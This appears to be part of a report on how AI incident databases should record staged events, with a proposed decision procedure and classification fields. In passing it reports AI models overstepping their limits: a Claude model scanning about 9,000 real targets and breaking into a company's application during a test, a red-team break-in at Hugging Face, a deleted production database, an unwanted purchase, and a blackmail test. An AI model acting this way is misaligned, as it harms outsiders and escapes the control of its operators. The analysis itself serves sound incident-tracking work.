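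Jacob told investigators that the engine had failed and that he did not know where the wreckage was. In fact he had it lifted out by helicopter, cut it up and threw the pieces into rubbish bins. He posted the video, with the wallet promotion, two days before Christmas. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revoked his pilot certificate the following April, as the Santa Barbara Independent's *YouTuber Trevor Jacob’s Pilot License Revoked Following Scathing FAA Report* described. In December 2023 a judge sentenced him to six months in prison for obstructing the investigation.

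The NTSB kept the crash in its records. Its *Aviation Investigation Final Report* has an ordinary accident number and records a destroyed plane and one minor injury, but it lists the defining event as "Security/criminal event". The probable cause, reproduced in Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 270066* (2021), is the pilot's decision to crash the plane intentionally. Researchers can therefore exclude the crash from a study of engine failures or find it for a study of publicity stunts.

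The NTSB excludes such events at a later stage. Its *Statistical Reviews* include accidents involving suicide, sabotage, stolen aircraft or terrorism in the accident counts but not in the accident rates. Presumably this is because a rate should show how often flying goes wrong by itself, and a hijacking is little evidence of that. In its statistics for 2001, the year of the September 11 attacks, the NTSB also added a separate table of illegal acts involving airlines, going back to 1982.

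Boeing's annual accident statistics are an example of an exclusion rule. They leave out sabotage, hijacking and experimental test flights, according to *Boeing Annual Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents*, a description of the series. Excluding test flights makes some sense, because Boeing divides accidents by the departures of the commercial fleet, and a prototype is not yet part of that fleet. But the totals therefore omit accidents in manufacturers' test programmes, including Boeing's own.

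Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) includes accidents during maintenance tests, training flights and demonstrations. It puts them in the same row as accidents on ferry and positioning flights, which move a plane without passengers. The row contains 122 of the 2,219 accidents since 1959. About a quarter of the people killed in those 122 accidents (66 of 256) were not on board the plane, compared with under 3% for passenger flights. Much of the difference must come from how few people these flights carry, but leaving out the row would hide those 66 deaths.

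Exclusion also works badly when nobody yet knows what happened. Air India Flight 171 crashed in June 2025, killing 241 people on board. Boeing left the crash out of its April 2026 summary because an ICAO study group still classed the type of occurrence as unknown. The summary lists 67 onboard deaths for 2025. Including Flight 171 would have raised the total to 308.

An AI dataset that excluded staged events would have simpler counts, and its editors could reject publicity stunts quickly. But it would lose the early warnings from tests, and would have to omit OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which began as a test. Its editors would also need to know whether an event was staged before they could enter it. The NTSB took 20 months to finish investigating Jacob's crash even though it could demand to see the wreckage, while the editors of an AI dataset mostly have only news articles.

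### Separation: drug trials, software flaws and AI issues

Medicine handles reports of side effects in clinical trials separately from those in ordinary use. In an American drug trial, the company or institution responsible must report serious, unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused. It knows how many people took the drug and can compare them with people who did not. Once the drug is on sale, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects through MedWatch, a public programme, but nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

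Drug regulators need both clinical trials and reports from ordinary use. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of missing it. About 100 cases would occur among a million patients in ordinary use, although the reports alone might not prove that the drug caused them.

Volunteers in drug trials consent to the risk, but liver damage in a volunteer still counts as a side effect. Medicine keeps trial data separate from data on ordinary use because they support different conclusions, not because harm to a volunteer matters less. That is a good reason to analyze AI trials differently, but not to ignore injuries that happen in them.

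Wei and Heim's study of nine industries notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. The drawback is that somebody has to connect the systems. In an FAA database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported. If an AI test and the harm it caused went into unconnected collections, researchers could miss the link or count one event twice.

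Computer security records flaws separately from attacks but links the two. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list that gives each known software flaw a number, whether or not anyone has used the flaw in an attack. Reports of breaches go elsewhere but can cite the same number. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of the listed flaws that attackers are known to have used. A company can therefore fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, and find out later whether anyone did.

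In 2022, the AI Incident Database separated incidents from issues, partly on the model of CVE. McGregor and colleagues argued that people should not need to see a breach before they deal with a known weakness. They also borrowed the two tiers from American aviation, where operators must report accidents but usually report lesser incidents voluntarily. If governments start to penalise companies for hiding AI incidents, a lower tier could let a company disclose first and argue about the classification later.

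The database's announcement of the split included an early example of a staged event. Researchers had altered street signs slightly and shown that the changes could fool machine learning systems. McGregor and colleagues classed the report as an issue because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

This split works well for simulations such as the Claude blackmail test. It works less well for live trials, because it separates events by harm, not by whether someone staged them. The newsroom vending machine lost real money, so it went into the incident collection alongside ordinary accidents. McGregor and colleagues add that the choice usually depends on whether someone alleges that the event meets the stricter definition. A journalist's joke that a trial was a disaster could therefore affect which collection the trial goes into.

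Issues also lack the fields for deployers, harmed parties and systems that incident records have under the guide by Atherton and McGregor. A researcher who wants to know which companies' models failed in tests would therefore have to read the issue reports one by one.

Keeping one list for tests and another for ordinary use would make it hard to classify tests that affect real systems. In a cybersecurity test that Anthropic ran with the company Irregular, a Claude model could not reach its fictional target. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page, it then scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into a real company's application, stopping when it recognised that the host was real. Because this simulation led to a real break-in, it would belong on both lists.

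### Inclusion with a label: 7,725 security incidents

On 3 June 2026, a developer with the username emmanuelgjr announced *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a dataset of 7,725 "real-world and research" security incidents. According to the announcement, users can filter entries by how carefully they were checked, using a "quality_tier" field with the values "curated", "reviewed" and "auto".

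This field does not show whether an event was staged. A carefully checked entry could describe a laboratory attack, so a user who kept only the curated entries might wrongly assume that they all involved real victims. That user would also lose any robbery whose entry had not been checked.

The dataset has another field, category, that comes much closer. According to the documentation for *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, each entry is categorized as real-world, research, red-team, vulnerability disclosure, threat report or policy. With this label, the developer can collect many kinds of evidence in one place, and an analyst who wants only real attacks can quickly select them.

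But the categories overlap, and an editor could choose only one. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face came out of a red-team test and had a real-world victim. If the editor chose "red-team", an analyst who selected real-world events would miss one of the year's best-known break-ins.

A label also can't fix a definition that is too broad. The dataset counts published software flaws and reproducible research attacks as incidents. It also includes one entry for each probe in garak, a program that tests language models for weaknesses. A probe is a type of test, not something that happened to someone on a particular date. Anyone who quotes the total of 7,725 without using the labels is counting some things that aren't events.

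People tend to skip labels. The announcement includes sample code that selects every prompt injection entry without filtering by category. A user who copied it and counted the results would mix attacks by criminals with demonstrations by researchers.

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the website of the catalogue that Kumar and colleagues analysed, has a better design. One field records how an event came to light, with values for attacks or misuse observed in the wild, failures without an attacker, disclosed vulnerabilities and research demonstrations. Another field records whether anyone suffered real harm. A test that hurts an outsider can therefore be recorded as both a research demonstration and a case of real harm.

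Enkrypt AI argues that when a list mixes real harm with demonstrations, "the counts mean nothing". That is a fair warning about totals, but it is too strong for a labelled list, where users can separate the two. Some trials still don't fit clearly into the registry's fields. The journalists who fooled the newsroom vending machine were in a sense attacking a real system, but the company testing it had invited them to, so an editor could classify the case as either misuse in the wild or a research demonstration.

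### Inclusion without a label

The OECD's monitor already includes staged events on the same terms as accidents. One argument for this is that editors should not judge motives, because they cannot know what a company hoped would happen, and a company might claim after an embarrassing failure that it was only testing. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave speculation about motives, and their own interpretation of intent, out of incident descriptions. If the database accepts both fraud and carelessness, it seems odd to look into motives only when somebody has arranged a test.

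The other argument is that small failures can warn of large ones. An agent that gives away a fish might later give away a company's savings for much the same reason. Frase and Dixon recommend collecting reports of frequent minor problems as well as rare severe ones, because the minor reports encourage developers to take precautions. American aviation rules likewise define an incident as something short of an accident that "affects or could affect the safety of operations".

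Both arguments are good reasons to keep staged events, but they do little to justify leaving them unlabelled. An editor can record that a run was a test without guessing at a motive, because the organiser has usually announced it. A small failure is also a more useful warning if readers can see that 70 people spent three weeks trying to cause it. Frase and Dixon themselves want different reporting criteria for different types of event.

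Unlabelled records also go out of date without anyone noticing. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is dated 20 July, the day before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility. Its summary describes an attack by an autonomous agent and does not mention a test. Another entry in the monitor names OpenAI's models, but a reader who finds only the 20 July entry will be misled. With a field for the setting, an editor could have entered "unclear" on 20 July and changed it the next day.

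### A decision procedure

No single rule suits every staged event. Exclusion is right for fabricated events, a separate category suits simulations, and labels work best for live trials with real consequences. An editor can choose among them by asking five questions in order:

1. **Did it happen?** The evidence should support both the event and the part an AI system played in it. If it does not, the editor leaves the event out and keeps a note of the reason.
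2. **Was the harm real?** Near harm is enough for an incident in the AI Incident Database, but makes an event a hazard for the OECD. If there was neither harm nor near harm, the editor files the event as an issue or hazard if it shows a real danger, and otherwise leaves it out.
3. **Who bore the harm?** If it fell on anyone outside the test, the event is an incident.
4. **Had they agreed?** If the harm fell only on people who took part, the editor asks whether they had agreed to this particular trial and whether the result stayed within its limits. If not, the event is an incident. If so, it is an accepted loss, which goes into the dataset but not into the main total.
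5. **Was the failure sought?** The answer never removes an event. It tells analysts whether to use the event when they rank causes or estimate how often something goes wrong in ordinary use.

The easiest questions to answer come early. Investigators knew almost immediately that Jacob's plane had crashed, but took much longer to establish why. An editor who asked about intention first might also wrongly dismiss the break-in at Hugging Face as a successful test, because OpenAI's testers wanted their models to attempt cyberattacks.

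An editor could instead file accepted losses as issues, which would keep the incident collection cleaner. But that decision may depend on a fact that comes out later, such as the size of a trial's budget. If the event already has an incident record, an editor can correct one field without moving the record or breaking links to it. Editors can then publish the two counts together, such as 28 incidents and 3 accepted losses.

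Accepted losses should include only money and property. If a volunteer in a robot trial breaks an arm, the injury should count in the main total even though the volunteer knew the risk, just as a side effect counts in a drug trial. Otherwise, a company could keep serious injuries out of the main total by asking volunteers to sign a form.

A company might also claim, after an ordinary failure, that it was running a trial. Editors can guard against this by asking for evidence that predates the failure, such as a test plan, an invitation to participants or a message setting the budget. Without it, they should treat the event as ordinary use.

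### The fields

One classification scheme that the AI Incident Database has used includes a field for "Probable level of intent". Of 100 classified incidents, 72 were accidents, 24 were unclear and 4 were "deliberate or expected". That last category would include both a fraudster's scam and a company's stress test. Another field separates harm from near misses, which helps with the second question but not the others.

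Five short fields would be enough to record the answers that existing fields miss:

| Field | Possible values | Who would fill it in | Where two editors might disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Ordinary use, live trial, simulation, demonstration, unclear | The contributor, from the article; an editor confirms it | Lemkin's Replit project was partly a trial and partly a real app |
| Organiser | The name of whoever arranged the run | The contributor; an editor confirms it | The newsroom trial involved Anthropic, Andon Labs and the Journal |
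| Consent of each harmed party | Agreed and within limits, agreed but limits broken, did not agree, unclear | An editor, after asking the organiser if necessary | The newsroom loss may have exceeded the budget |
| Failure sought | Yes (and by whom), no, unclear | An editor, using only what the people involved have stated | Anthropic wanted to find weaknesses, but told the agent to make a profit |
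| Basis | One sentence, with a source and date | The editor who made the decision | Editors may trust an organiser's own account to different degrees |

Consent should be recorded separately for each harmed party, because a single answer for the whole Hugging Face break-in would not distinguish OpenAI from the outsiders. A test of someone else's product does not need its own setting, because the record will already show that the organiser is neither the developer nor the deployer.

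Most records would need only the first field, because editors can skip the other four when the setting is ordinary use. A language model could suggest the setting from the attached articles. MIT's *Incident overview* reports that its classifier agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but that result is for other fields. The database's guide already requires editors to check anything that software suggests against the source.

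Old records would take more work. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents in the first half of 2026, and at two minutes each, an editor would need about 50 hours to fill in the setting for all of them. Atherton and McGregor prefer to do such work as a planned audit, with a record of the changes, instead of asking editors to research each old entry they happen to open. Until the audit is finished, a blank field must mean that nobody has checked, not that the event was unplanned.

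Editors could start without adding any fields. The guide's description template already includes the setting in which somebody used the system, so editors could state in the description of the newsroom vending machine that it was a trial.

Before relying on the fields, a dataset should have two editors fill them in separately for the same sample of records. Simple agreement would be a misleading measure because most events are not staged. If each editor marked 5% of the records as staged completely at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

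**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

If the editors agreed on 97% of the records, kappa would be (0.97 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.68. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.68 is reasonable but much less impressive than 97%. The sample should include many likely staged events, since a random sample of 100 records might contain only a few.

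### The procedure applied

The table applies the five questions to the main cases. A dash means that an earlier answer has made the question unnecessary.

| Case | Did it happen? | Was the harm real? | Who bore it? | Had they agreed? | Was the failure sought? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promobot's Tesla crash | Almost certainly not as described | – | – | – | – | Leave out, with a note |
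| Bard's telescope error | Yes | Uncertain; the share price had other possible causes | Google and its shareholders | Shareholders had not | No | Incident only if the editor accepts the link to the share price; otherwise an issue |
| XPeng robot's fall in Shenzhen | Yes | None known | – | – | No | Leave out unless the fall caused damage |
| Robot that hit a spectator in Chengdu | Yes | Yes, an injury | The spectator | No | No | Incident, with its own record |
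| Optimus robot's fall in Miami | Yes, but AI may not have been in control | None known | – | – | No | Leave out unless new evidence appears |
| Robot that kicked a boy in Xinjiang | Yes, but a person may have been in control | Yes, though not serious | The boy | No | No | Incident, with the doubt noted |
| Claude blackmail test | Yes | No | – | – | Yes | Issue |
| Vending machine in Anthropic's office | Yes | A small loss | The organisers | Yes | Partly; staff tried to provoke it | Accepted loss |
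| Vending machine in the newsroom | Yes | A small loss | One or more of the organisers | Yes, probably within the limits | Yes | Accepted loss |
| Operator's eggs | Yes | Yes, but tiny | Fowler | Not to a purchase | No | Minor incident |
| Replit's deleted database | Yes | Yes, disruption | SaaStr and Lemkin | Not to the deletion | No | Incident |
| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and OpenAI | Only OpenAI had | Attacks were, but not on outsiders | Incident |
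| Anthropic's test with Irregular | Yes | Yes, a break-in | A real company | No | Only against a fictional target | Incident |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Yes | Arguably near harm | The police | No | No | Near harm, or an issue for a stricter editor |
| Edits to the German wiki | Yes | Yes, unwanted work | The moderators | No | No | Minor incident |
| Malicious code in AISI's test | Yes | Near harm | A maintainer and the software's users | No | Not against real people | Incident in the AI Incident Database; hazard for the OECD |

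The most awkward result is probably that Operator's egg purchase, which cost Fowler perhaps $20 more than he wanted to spend, goes into the main total, while the newsroom's loss of several hundred dollars does not. An editor who finds this absurd could treat the purchase as a mere inconvenience and file it as an issue, as long as they would do the same if an ordinary customer had lost the money.

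The newsroom result is the most likely to change. If Anthropic or the Journal confirmed that the loss exceeded the agreed budget, an editor would change the consent field to "agreed but limits broken" and move the vending machine case into the main total.
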